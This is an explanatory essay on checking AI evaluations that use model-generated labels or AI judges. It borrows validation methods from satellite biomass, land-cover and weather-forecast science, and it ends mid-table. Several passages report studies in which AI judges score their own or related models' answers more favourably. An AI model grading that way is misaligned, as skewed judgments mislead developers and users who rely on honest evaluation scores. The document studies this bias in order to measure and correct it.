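# Validating AI evaluations whose reference labels come from other models: methods from Earth observation

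## How satellite products and AI evaluations come to rely on modelled references

An AI evaluation scores a system's answers to a set of questions against reference labels, which are the answers or verdicts treated as correct. Many evaluations now take these labels from a second AI model because human labelling is slow and expensive. The second model also makes mistakes, and these affect the first system's score. Scientists who measure the Earth from satellites have faced the same problem for decades. A satellite map of forest or soil can cover the whole globe, but the measurements that could confirm it cover very little, so scientists often have to check one map against another.

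Two terms apply to both fields. The system under test is the AI system or satellite product being evaluated. A modelled reference is a set of labels or values produced by a model rather than by direct observation.

Space agencies coordinate much of their satellite work through the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), which has 67 members and associates (CEOS, 2026). CEOS was founded in 1984 and set up its Working Group on Calibration and Validation the same year, according to the Japanese space agency's history, *CEOS 40 Years of Achievement and Legacy* (JAXA, 2024). A subgroup for land products writes the protocols agencies use to check their maps. It divides its work into 12 focus areas, including biomass, soil moisture and land cover.

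### From radiation to a map of forest biomass

An instrument on the ground responds to what is immediately around it, but a satellite sensor, hundreds of kilometres up or more, records only radiation: reflected sunlight, heat or microwaves from the surface, or the echo of the satellite's own radar pulse. An algorithm then estimates the desired quantity from that radiation, a step known as retrieval. Tijl Verhoelst of the Royal Belgian Institute for Space Aeronomy, writing in Eos in 2017, stressed that retrieval needs assumptions and auxiliary information, which introduce their own errors. For soil moisture, the algorithm typically starts from microwaves, which are affected by water in the soil. For land cover, a classifier uses the light from each pixel to assign it a class such as forest, cropland or water.

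Forest biomass, the dry mass of woody vegetation per hectare, takes a longer chain of steps. Santoro, Cartus and colleagues (2026), in *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data*, documented one such chain for 40 countries, in pixels of 20 by 20 metres. Their raw material was backscatter, the strength of the radar echo, from the European Sentinel-1 and Japanese ALOS-2 satellites. From there they proceeded as follows:

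1. A physical model divides the echo from a forest into a part from the ground and a part from the vegetation, in proportions that depend on how dense and how tall the canopy is. To set the model up, the team needed to know what bare ground and full canopy look like to the radar, and they found such places with the help of another map, of tree cover.
2. They ran the model backwards, from the observed echo to the volume of standing wood that would produce it, and averaged the results over many images.
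3. They multiplied the volume by a typical wood density for broadleaved or coniferous trees, which gives the mass of the stems.
4. Equations from earlier field studies added the branches and foliage.

Researchers estimate biomass without weighing any trees. Santoro and colleagues write that it "can only be inferred by means of mathematical models". Better sensors reduce the number of modelling steps but do not eliminate them. The European Space Agency's Biomass satellite, in orbit since 29 April 2025, carries a radar whose longer wavelength penetrates the canopy to the trunks and branches. ESA (2025) still describes the satellite's measurements as a proxy for carbon storage.

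### Why maps stand in for measurements

Ground measurements of forest biomass, which are used to check satellite maps, are themselves modelled references, though fairly good ones. *The Importance of Consistent Global Forest Aboveground Biomass Product Validation* (Duncanson, Armston and colleagues, 2019) points out that truly validating a biomass map would mean felling, drying and weighing the trees, which is undesirable or impossible for most forests. Field teams instead measure stem diameters and heights, note the species, and apply an allometric equation, a formula that predicts a tree's mass from its size. The equations come from trees that were felled and weighed, sometimes fewer than 30 and mostly small. They often have systematic errors that grow with tree size, which matters a good deal in the tropics, where a few large trees may hold about half of a landscape's biomass.

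There are also too few plots. CEOS (2026), in its work plan for land product validation, called the scarcity of long-term, reliable and representative reference data a "fundamental and persistent challenge", with vast regions of the Southern Hemisphere badly under-sampled. Many forest inventory plots also cover less than a quarter of a hectare, while a pixel in a wide-area biomass map may cover 25 to 100 hectares (500 metres to a kilometre across). Such a plot samples at most one per cent of the pixel, and forest varies a lot over such distances. Duncanson and colleagues cite work in which plots of this size typically introduced errors of 30%. Bigger plots reduce the mismatch, but the same budget buys fewer of them, so they cover fewer kinds of forest.

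The usual solution is an intermediate map. An aircraft scans the forest with lidar, which measures distances by laser, and researchers use the field plots under the flight path to fit a model that predicts biomass from the lidar data. The resulting local map covers far more ground than the plots, and researchers can average its pixels to match the satellite product they are checking. *LiDAR-based reference aboveground biomass maps for tropical forests* (2024) released maps for this purpose. *Loss of tropical moist broadleaf forest has turned Africa's forests from a carbon sink into a source* (2025) built its biomass model on half the pixels of lidar maps from six sites in Gabon and Kenya and validated the resulting map on the other half. It also compared the map with 10,837 field plots across the continent, which is a more demanding test because the same lidar model produced both halves of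 each lidar map.

Duncanson and colleagues warn that errors in a local map carry over into the larger map that relies on it. The practice is still common, and not only for forests. The land-cover group at CEOS lists regional maps among the best available references for medium-resolution land-cover products. Researchers also use global analysis systems, which combine a weather model with observations, as an intermediary to compare satellite datasets that have no good ground match. Loew, Bell and colleagues (2017) reviewed these practices in *Validation practices for satellite-based Earth observation data across communities* and found that researchers often choose references pragmatically, using what is available.

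### The same substitution in AI evaluation

In AI, expert time is scarce. A free-text answer to a medical question needs a physician to mark it, and *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from language models, gives the usual reasons for seeking an alternative, which are that physician review is expensive and varies from one physician to the next. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) drew on seven earlier studies to assemble 9,217 physician scores from 11 evaluators. A language model can mark that many answers for very little money, and can mark many more if needed.

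A model can enter an evaluation at different points. It may act as a judge, grading the outputs of the system under test. *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a benchmark built on long medical dialogues, uses a single fixed judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which receives the question, the correct answer and the candidate answer, and returns a 1 or a 0. The developers first tried several judges, whose verdicts agreed completely with one another and with human review. They attributed this to the narrowness of the task, which seems right, since comparing a short answer with a key is among the easiest judging tasks.

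A model may also write the answer key. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the key is an automatically generated list of criteria for each clinical case. Two physicians reviewed 292 of the criteria, from 50 randomly chosen cases, and approved them with high consensus (0.89 on an agreement index that reaches 1 when reviewers agree perfectly). An error in a criterion affects more results than a judge's error on one answer, because every system tested is graded against the same criterion.

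Models also label or vet whole datasets before anyone uses them in a test. *AMNESIA* (2026), a benchmark for removing medical information from trained models, used a panel of three language models to check disease labels and a sample of 1,000 question-and-answer pairs.

How far such labels can be trusted depends heavily on the task, so a judge that does well on summaries may not be reliable for diagnoses. The medical evidence reviewed in *AI Consilium* is mixed. One study found high agreement between AI judges and people on clinical summaries. In another, which used real cases, the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. A third compared five AI judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some criteria, and pooling the judges into a jury helped only slightly. *AI Consilium* concludes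 that developers should validate a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

AI evaluators have one advantage over forest scientists. They can pay a physician to mark any answer in a medical evaluation, whereas nobody can weigh a square kilometre of forest. The physician's mark is still an imperfect reference. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) collected physicians' annotations on 3,800 sets of questions and answers. Its first research question was how consistent the physicians were, ahead of how well the nine models it tested performed as graders.

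### Two senses of validation

The CEOS glossary defines validation as "assessing, by independent means, the quality of the data products" that a system produces. The key word is "independent", which Duncanson and colleagues take to mean using reference data that played no part in making the product and, ideally, having a third party do the checking.

Metrology, the science of measurement, asks for more. There, validation means confirming that a result meets stated requirements, and that those requirements are adequate for an intended use. Loew and colleagues spell out the difference: it is not enough for the reported uncertainties to be realistic, they also have to be small enough for what the user plans to do. (The CEOS glossary lists a variant close to this one as well, so the two camps overlap.)

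Whether the European biomass maps are accurate enough depends on their use. Compared with national forest inventories, their errors exceeded 50% of the reference value for single pixels but fell below 30%, with mostly negligible bias, for larger areas such as administrative units. A government adding up the carbon in its provinces may find that good enough, but a landowner valuing one stand of trees should not rely on the map. CEOS grades validation from stage 0 to stage 4, and biomass products are currently at stage 2. These stages describe how thorough the checking has been and leave users to judge whether a product suits their purpose.

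The same goes for a judge. If its scores are accurate to within five percentage points, it can distinguish a system that gets 50% of its answers right from one that gets 90%, but not one that gets 84% from one that gets 86%.

### Error, uncertainty and the medical answers

People in Earth observation often use "error" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, as Loew and colleagues complain. Error is a single number, the difference between a measured value and the true one, and is usually unknown because the true value is unknown. Uncertainty is the stated spread of values that the quantity could reasonably have. Where the true value cannot be obtained at all, the definition of error can change slightly. Duncanson and colleagues, for example, define error in biomass as the deviation from the field estimate.

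Errors have a random part, which averages out over many measurements, and a systematic part, which does not. The systematic part is called bias (strictly, bias is an estimate of it). Santoro and colleagues found both kinds of error in their maps. At a site in Romania, the map explained only 15% of the variation in wood volume between field plots at full resolution, but 76% after averaging to one-kilometre pixels and nearly all of it beyond five kilometres, because the random errors cancelled. Where the true biomass was around 300 tonnes per hectare, however, the maps were too low because the method set an incorrect limit on the highest biomass it could return, and averaging cannot correct that. In Germany, Poland and their neighbours, the map underestimated wood volume because the tree-cover map used for calibration, itself a modelled product, reported no tree cover on pastures, and this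 error skewed the model.

Suppose an AI system answers 2,000 medical questions and a judge marks 1,400 of the answers, or 70%, as right. The evaluation is meant to estimate the share that is actually right, meaning that clinicians following an agreed procedure for settling disagreements would accept the answer. The random choice of questions makes this estimate uncertain by about two percentage points either way. With 200,000 questions, that uncertainty would shrink to a fifth of a point, but the error from any tendency of the judge to pass bad answers or fail good ones would not shrink.

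Those two tendencies need to be measured separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard pair of measures from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that it rejects. Youden's J is the sum of the two minus one, so a perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and therefore a J of 0, although its pass rate is 100% however bad the answers are.

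A model judge can agree with humans on most items and still miss many of the unsupported ones. *AMNESIA* reports counts for about 900 items that both people and the models had marked as supported or unsupported. One model, MedGemma, agreed with the human verdict 91% of the time. It accepted 805 of the 869 items that people considered supported, a sensitivity of 93%. But it rejected only 16 of the 30 that people considered unsupported, so its specificity was 53% and its J about 0.46. The 53% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 30 items. Overall agreement was high mainly because almost all the items in the sample were supported.

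The 70% for the 2,000 medical answers could therefore be too high or too low, and we cannot tell which from the judge's verdicts alone. Correcting it requires estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which have to come from answers that both the judge and clinicians have marked.

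## Checking that the reference does not share the system's errors

A judge's mistakes do the most harm when they occur on the same answers as the mistakes of the system under test. Suppose the system in the medical example recommends an outdated dose, and the judge learned that dose from the same old guidelines. The judge passes the answer, and the score goes up. A judge with different gaps in its knowledge would probably have rejected it. Two sources have independent errors if their errors do not tend to occur on the same items. An evaluator should check early whether the judge's errors are independent of the system's, because many methods for correcting a score assume they are.

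### Tracing both sides to their sources

In metrology, a result is traceable if an unbroken chain of comparisons links it to an agreed standard, with a stated uncertainty at every link. For example, an inspector checks a shop's scales against certified weights, a laboratory checks those weights against more accurate ones, and so on up to the national standard for the kilogram.

Loew and colleagues explain that satellite data rarely have a complete traceability chain. Engineers calibrate a sensor in the laboratory before launch but cannot repeat the procedure in space, so comparing the data with a reference is often the only way to link them to a standard. The best references are fully traceable ground measurements, known as fiducial reference measurements. Others are based on loosely agreed community standards.

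For the medical answers, the top of the chain is a group of clinicians who follow an agreed marking procedure. A judge is traceable to them if someone has compared its verdicts with theirs and reported how often they differ. If the judge has only been compared with another model, the chain ends at that model.

Writing out the chain also shows where the reference and the system under test meet. An evaluator can do it in four steps:

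1. List what lies behind the reference labels: the observations or documents, the models and their training data, any auxiliary inputs, and the people who labelled or checked anything, with the instructions they had.
2. Make the same list for the system under test.
3. Mark everything that appears on both lists, or may do.
4. For each mark, work out what error it could cause on both sides, and test for that error.

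Auxiliary inputs are easy to forget. The Belgian Science Policy Office's *V.2 Accuracy of data* describes two satellite products of land surface temperature, from the MODIS and VIIRS sensors, that look very similar over the Namibian desert. Both are on average more than 4 degrees lower than measurements from weather stations at Gobabeb, because the algorithms used wrong values for emissivity, a measure of how efficiently a surface gives off heat. A list that covered only the sensors would have missed this error.

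For the medical evaluation, suppose that the judge comes from the same developer as the system and that another developer's model wrote the answer key. The lists might then look like this:

| | Behind the system under test | Behind the reference labels | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer A's large model | Judge: developer A's small model | Yes, same family |
| Training text | Web pages, journals, textbooks | Much the same | Probably |
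| Model-written data | Practice answers from developer B's model | Answer key from developer B's model | Yes |
| Guidelines | Editions available at training | Editions available when A and B trained their models | Probably |
| People | Physicians hired to rate answers | Two physicians who reviewed the key | Ask who recruited them |

Sometimes the list is enough to rule out a reference. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of AI judges on the older version of RewardBench instead of RewardBench 2. Several categories in RewardBench 2 took their correct answers from language models, including a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude, and the panel contained models from both families.

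More often the list has gaps, because developers of commercial models publish little about their training data. An empty "shared" column therefore doesn't rule out shared training data.

### Why held-out training data are not independent

Machine-learning developers usually test a classifier on labelled examples held back from training. Mapmakers do this too, but *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), the protocol that CEOS endorsed in November 2025, advises against treating it as validation. The protocol accepts held-out data as a reference only if the training data were a probability sample, in which every location had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Even then it does not recommend the practice, because the held-out labels carry the same kinds of error as the labels the classifier learned from.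 If the labellers mistook oil-palm plantations for natural forest, the classifier learns to do the same, and its mistake matches the held-out labels and is scored as correct.

Like Duncanson and colleagues, the protocol's editors want the reference labels produced separately from the map, if possible by different people. These interpreters should not know the map's labels for the places they label.

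A map and its reference data can overlap in some ways, as long as their errors don't coincide. The same location may appear in both the training data and the validation sample if the labels were produced independently. Mapmakers may use the map itself to divide a region into strata for sampling. They may also use the same satellite images for the map and the reference if the reference labels come from a more accurate method, typically a person studying each sampled location. According to Tyukavina and colleagues, position errors in the reference are usually independent of the map's errors, but class errors may coincide with them, especially when the same interpreters labelled both the training and validation data or had seen the map.

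The argument applies to AI with little change. A developer is in the mapmaker's position if they have a model write 50,000 questions with answers, train a system on 48,000 of them and test it on the rest. The test shows whether the system can reproduce the model's answers to new questions, but those answers may be wrong.

The rule against seeing the map's label also applies to AI evaluations. The two physicians who approved the grading criteria in *LiveMedBench* saw the model's criteria while doing so. Having them write their own criteria for the same cases before seeing the model's, then comparing the two, would have been a stronger check, though a slower one.

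### How shared errors change a ranking

In *About the Pitfall of Erroneous Validation Data*, Radoux and Bogaert (2020) simulated what happens when a reference shares errors with one of the maps it is used to compare. They took a detailed land-cover map of Wallonia, in southern Belgium, with eight classes and about four billion pixels, and treated it as the truth. From it they generated six maps with known errors and true accuracies from 79.8% to 93.3%.

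They then built two kinds of reference. Some had errors scattered independently of the maps. Each of the others copied half of one map's errors and was correct everywhere else. With each of these references, the map whose errors it copied ranked first. The table gives the results for three of the references, in per cent.

| True accuracy of the map | Score with independent errors (reference 90.1% correct) | Score when sharing errors with the 79.8% map (reference 89.9% correct) | Score when sharing errors with the 92.0% map (reference 96.0% correct) |
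|---|---|---|---|
| 79.8 | 72.2 | **89.8** | 77.2 |
| 80.8 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 78.2 |
| 83.2 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 80.1 |
| 92.0 | 83.1 | 83.3 | **96.0** |
| 92.4 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 89.1 |
| 93.3 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 89.7 |

The first two references are almost equally accurate, and five of the six maps score nearly the same against both. The worst map's score rises from 72.2% to 89.8%, which takes it from last place to first. Knowing that a reference is 90% correct therefore does not help much in judging a ranking. Even against the third reference, which is 96% correct, the wrong map scores highest.

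When the reference's errors were independent of the maps' errors, every score was too low, by up to about nine points for references that were 90% correct, but the ranking of the maps did not change. Radoux and Bogaert conclude that a large, imperfect reference can identify the best map if its errors are independent of those of all the maps. Tyukavina and colleagues add that the ranking is also unaffected if the reference's errors coincide with those of every map to the same degree.

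The 50% overlap was a setting chosen for a simulation, and a real reference might share much less. But the arrangement is realistic, because an AI leaderboard with a single judge often includes one or two models related to that judge among many unrelated ones. Any shared errors then help some entrants and not others.

### Weather forecasts scored against their own training data

Weather forecasting offers a real case, and it is better documented than most because thousands of stations and balloons provide a second reference. The usual reference is ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre runs an earlier version of its own physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and repeatedly corrects it with more than ten million observations a day. The result covers the globe on a regular grid, but where observations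 are sparse, the values depend more on the model and may contain the model's biases.

Practically all AI weather models learn from ERA5, and researchers then score them against it. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a systematic comparison of AI weather and climate models, requires participants to train the AI parts of their models on ERA5 alone, using the years 1979 to 2014, and evaluates the results against ERA5 for 2015 to 2024. In the terms of the land-cover protocol, those last ten years are held-out training data. Testing on them shows whether a model performs well on new weather but cannot expose an error that runs through all of ERA5. The organisers acknowledge that observations poorly constrain ERA5's surface rainfall and some of its climate trends.

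ERA5 can be used a third time, to supply the forecasts' initial conditions, as in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025).

The overlap matters most when comparing an AI model with a physics-based one such as the IFS. The AI models learned to reproduce ERA5, but the IFS was not tuned to do so. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023) calls this an unfair advantage. In its scorecards, ECMWF reports results against both its analysis (its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere) and direct observations.

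Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, scored seven AI models' forecasts of surface temperature and wind over India for 2022 against both ERA5 and 458 weather stations. Errors were 15 to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5, and about twice as large for forecasts 15 days ahead.

Some of that gap has causes other than shared errors. As with forest plots and map pixels, a station measures one spot while a forecast covers a whole grid cell, so the two would differ even if both were perfect. Station data also have faults. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) lists imperfect measurements, uneven coverage and breaks in the records. Gupta and colleagues suspect that Indian rain gauges read too low, which would make the models seem to predict too much rain.

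The same study also found that the models did best against data they had learned from, a pattern that coarse grid cells and faulty gauges would not produce. Six of the seven models had their smallest errors against ERA5, which made up some or all of their training data. The exception, Aurora, had trained on sixteen different model outputs and came closest to one of them, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast (HRES). GraphCast came closest to ERA5 for forecasts up to a day ahead and to HRES at longer range, most likely because its developers had fine-tuned it on five years of HRES data.

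A physics-based model can benefit in the same way. In *AIFS* (2024), ECMWF compared its AI model with the IFS, using the operational analysis as the reference. The AI model scored worse at one day ahead and on temperatures high in the atmosphere (at 100 hectopascals) over the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. Against weather-balloon measurements, it was no longer worse at one day ahead, and it scored better than the IFS on the high-level temperatures. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) warns that ERA5 can favour the AI models and that the operational analysis can favour the IFS. It also cites work in which AI models that did well against ERA5 had no advantage over physics-based models against station data.

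*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) repeated part of its comparison using the IFS analysis as the reference instead of ERA5, because the AI models had trained on ERA5, and found broadly consistent results. This gives some reassurance about the training advantage but is weak evidence about anything else, because both references come from versions of the same forecasting system and may share its biases. Balloon and station readings are a better test because they do not depend on that system.

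### Judges that favour their relatives

An AI judge may be right to rank its own developer's model first. Any study of favouritism therefore has to separate favouritism from quality, and the obvious way to do that fails.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI judges favour answers from other models in their own family. It uses four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge compared its own answers.

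How much more a judge supports its own family than the others is an unreliable measure of bias, because it also reflects the quality of the family's answers. The Qwen judge looked strongly biased by this measure, at 16 percentage points, and the Yi judge looked unbiased, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's the weakest. The measure's correlation with answer quality was 0.95.

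The researchers therefore kept the candidate fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, whose weak answers had hidden a bias as large as Qwen's. It was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 points for Llama.

Quality could still explain part of this if the related judge noticed merits that the others missed. To check, the team added human preferences to the statistical model, which did not reduce the effect. The human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so the check may have missed small differences in quality. The average effect of 6.7 points is large in practice, exceeding eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in a snapshot of the top ten on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard.

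Familiarity may be part of the cause. Judges gave each word fragment roughly twice the probability, on average, when the text came from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, although the study does not present this as a causal explanation.

Hiding the models' names does little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each judge's ranking of its own medical answers with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. On one of its question sets, Real-POCQi, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did. Answers from the judge's wider model family gained about as much. Revealing the names reduced the bias by only about eight per cent, and removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it.

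Self-preference varies between judge models. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores, while two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Evaluators therefore need to measure self-preference in the judge they plan to use rather than rely on a standard correction.

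### Different developers, same mistakes

The usual remedy is to pick a judge from another developer. This deals with a judge's favouritism towards models from its own family, but models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On the first leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

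Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture and more accurate models. Accuracy was a stronger predictor than company on the smaller leaderboard, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 points more often, while a shared company added 2.2 points. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so an evaluator who listed the sources of both would have found no shared source.

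To see the effect on evaluation, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly related ones, because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. This is a serious limitation when an older, cheaper model is used to grade a new one.

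Models also share errors on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and the errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the human figures come from earlier work, so the comparison is rough.

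Kohli's study is closest to the situation of someone choosing judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people for each of 1,000 items. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effectively independent judges:

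effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. For panels of human annotators on three such datasets, an estimate that treats the annotators as interchangeable gave values between 4.0 and 5.8.

The correlation between pairs of judges from the same family was only 0.05 higher than between pairs from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

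The effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so the ambiguity of some items does not explain the result. On those ambiguous items, a judge that disagrees with the majority may have a defensible reading. The panel consisted of models available in 2025. Newer models may differ, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives little reason to expect them to be more independent.

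Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether models from different families share fewer errors. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 open-weight models from five families to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share depends on how often each model errs as well as on the correlation, and it ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. A less accurate judge from another developer can therefore be a worse choice than an accurate one from the same developer.

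These models judged fixed claims, though, not each other's answers. When a judge grades a related model's writing, the favouritism that Awuni and colleagues measured is an additional source of error. A judge from another developer is still the better default if its accuracy is similar.

### Checks an evaluator can run

A judge swap is the cheapest test. The evaluator has judges from several other developers mark the same answers and compares the pass rates. Some judges are simply more lenient than others, so the test needs a second system, unrelated to any of the judges, as a control. Suppose the original judge passes 70% of the medical system's answers and the outside judges pass 64% on average. On the control system's answers to the same questions, the original judge passes 62% and the outsiders 61%. The original judge is 6 points more generous to its relative but only 1 point more generous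 to the stranger, which leaves about 5 points that look like favouritism. (Awuni and colleagues did not need this step, because their judges chose between two answers and so all had the same amount of support to give.)

Swapping judges can reveal only errors that the judges do not all share. If all of them learned the outdated dose, they will all mark it correct, much as two references built on the same weather model can share the same bias.

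Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that can detect some of these errors without correct labels. The evaluator writes pairs of claims in which exactly one must be true, for example that a drug's maximum daily dose is above four grams and that it is four grams or less. Each model judges the two claims separately. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. In the study, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30 and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer.

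The most informative test uses answers that clinicians have marked without seeing the judge's verdicts. For each system under test, the evaluator calculates the share of clinician-rejected answers that the judge passed. If the judge passes 30% of the wrong answers from a related system and 15% of those from other systems, its errors are not independent of that system's, even if the list of sources suggested otherwise. Kim and colleagues likewise advise calibrating every combination of judge and model against correct labels.

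This test takes clinicians' time, so some evaluators will hope to replace it with methods that estimate errors from agreement alone. One of these, triple collocation, compares three datasets and needs no trusted reference. Its standard form assumes that the datasets have independent errors, which is unlikely to hold for labels from three language models.

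## What agreement between models shows

Agreement between models is often the first evidence offered for a reference because it is cheap to measure. It requires a second model but no clinicians or field teams. Earth scientists use the term "intercomparison" for comparing products with one another without a trusted reference.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two maps give 150 and 300 tonnes of biomass for the same hectare in the same year, at least one is wrong or they measure different things. If both give 300 tonnes, they may both be right or they may share an error.

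### What intercomparison can find

Intercomparison catches gross errors. If one judge passes 95% of the medical answers and four others pass about 60%, the first thing to check is the prompt of the judge that passes 95%.

Comparing models also shows where the difficult cases are. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a comparison of several global maps of surface water. Every map was 98 to 100% accurate over the full sample, but accuracy ranged from 74 to 89% on shorelines, lakes and river banks, where such maps tend to go wrong. That study had reference labels, but places where maps disagree are easy to find without them and are sensible places to send experts.

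The products sometimes disagree because they define the same term differently. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) defines forest by land use, so a clear-cut that foresters will replant is still forest. Other maps define forest by tree cover and count the same clear-cut as forest loss, so two maps can disagree and both be right. Two AI judges can differ in the same way if one passes any answer that names the correct diagnosis and the other also requires the correct dose. Settling that disagreement would take a clearer marking guide rather than more labelling.

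The land-cover protocol accepts all these uses but says that such methods "should not replace the design-based accuracy assessment", meaning a check against independent labels for a probability sample. According to its history of the field, early studies of global land-cover maps reported where the maps agreed, but this didn't show which map was more accurate. Later studies converted each map's published error figures to a common set of classes, but the figures still weren't comparable because the producers had used different reference data. The protocol recommends checking all the maps against one reference sample with harmonised definitions.

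CEOS has the same concern about biomass. In the draft *Aboveground Woody Biomass Product Validation Good Practices Protocol*, Duncanson, Armston and colleagues (2020) expected new satellites to produce many maps that disagree, and warned that users would not know which to trust without consistent validation. Two well-known biomass maps had already disagreed.

### Two maps of tropical forest biomass

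In 2011 a team led by Sassan Saatchi of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published a biomass map of the whole tropics, with pixels of about one kilometre. In 2012 a team led by Alessandro Baccini of the Woods Hole Research Center published another, with pixels of about 500 metres. Both maps were meant to support schemes that pay countries to keep their forests standing, and both were widely used.

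The teams worked in much the same way:

1. They took millions of lidar readings of forest height from the same satellite instrument, the laser on NASA's ICESat.
2. They converted the readings to biomass with models fitted to a few hundred field plots, many of them directly under the laser's path.
3. They trained a statistical model to predict these biomass values from satellite images and terrain data, which cover every pixel.
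4. They held back part of the data for testing, 40% in Saatchi's case and 10% in Baccini's.

The held-back data came mostly or entirely from step 2, so the test could not reveal an error in the conversion from height to biomass. Mitchard (2011) had reported a similar problem with an earlier map of Africa by Baccini's group. That map explained 82% of the variation in biomass among held-back field plots, but independent and more widely spread field data gave little support for its accuracy.

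Saatchi and Baccini then co-wrote a direct comparison of their maps, *Uncertainty in the spatial distribution of tropical forest biomass* (Mitchard, Saatchi and colleagues, 2013). The totals were fairly close, at 203 and 228 billion tonnes of carbon, and the two estimates for a typical country differed by about 9%. But the maps differed greatly in central Amazonia, the Congo basin and southern Papua New Guinea, and neither was consistently higher. In Latin America's tropical forests, the most common values were around 240 tonnes per hectare in one map and 310 in the other.

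The comparison helped identify why the maps differed. The most likely reason for Baccini's higher totals was the allometric equation. Saatchi's team used one that includes tree height, while Baccini's team used one that leaves it out, which can raise estimates by 10 to 20%. The maps also differed in their images, statistical models and dates.

Mitchard and colleagues wrote that comparing the maps with each other was "of limited use" for confirming that either was valid, so they brought in outside data. The maps' country averages were two to three times further from the FAO's national statistics than from each other, although many tropical countries have little capacity to compile such statistics. The maps' totals for the Colombian Amazon were also 23% and 42% higher than those of a detailed airborne-lidar map. The lidar map had problems too, as none of its pixels exceeded 283 tonnes per hectare,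 although some of its calibration plots were above 300.

Even so, the team concluded that the relative agreement between the three "independent" maps gave some confidence in the methods. This seems too generous because, as the team notes in the same paper, all three maps came from a very similar chain of lidar heights, field plots, generic equations and extrapolation.

### Checking the maps against field plots

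The following year, *Markedly divergent estimates of Amazon forest carbon density from ground plots* (Mitchard, Feldpausch and colleagues, 2014) compared both maps with 413 field plots in nine countries. The table gives average biomass in tonnes per hectare for undisturbed forest. The last column comes from a map the team interpolated from the plots.

| Region | Saatchi map | Baccini map | Field plots |
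|---|---|---|---|
| All Amazonia | 255.0 | 285.5 | 287.0 |
| Guyana, Suriname and French Guiana | 279.5 | 278.8 | 387.9 |
| South-western Amazonia | 283.2 | 290.5 | 244.3 |

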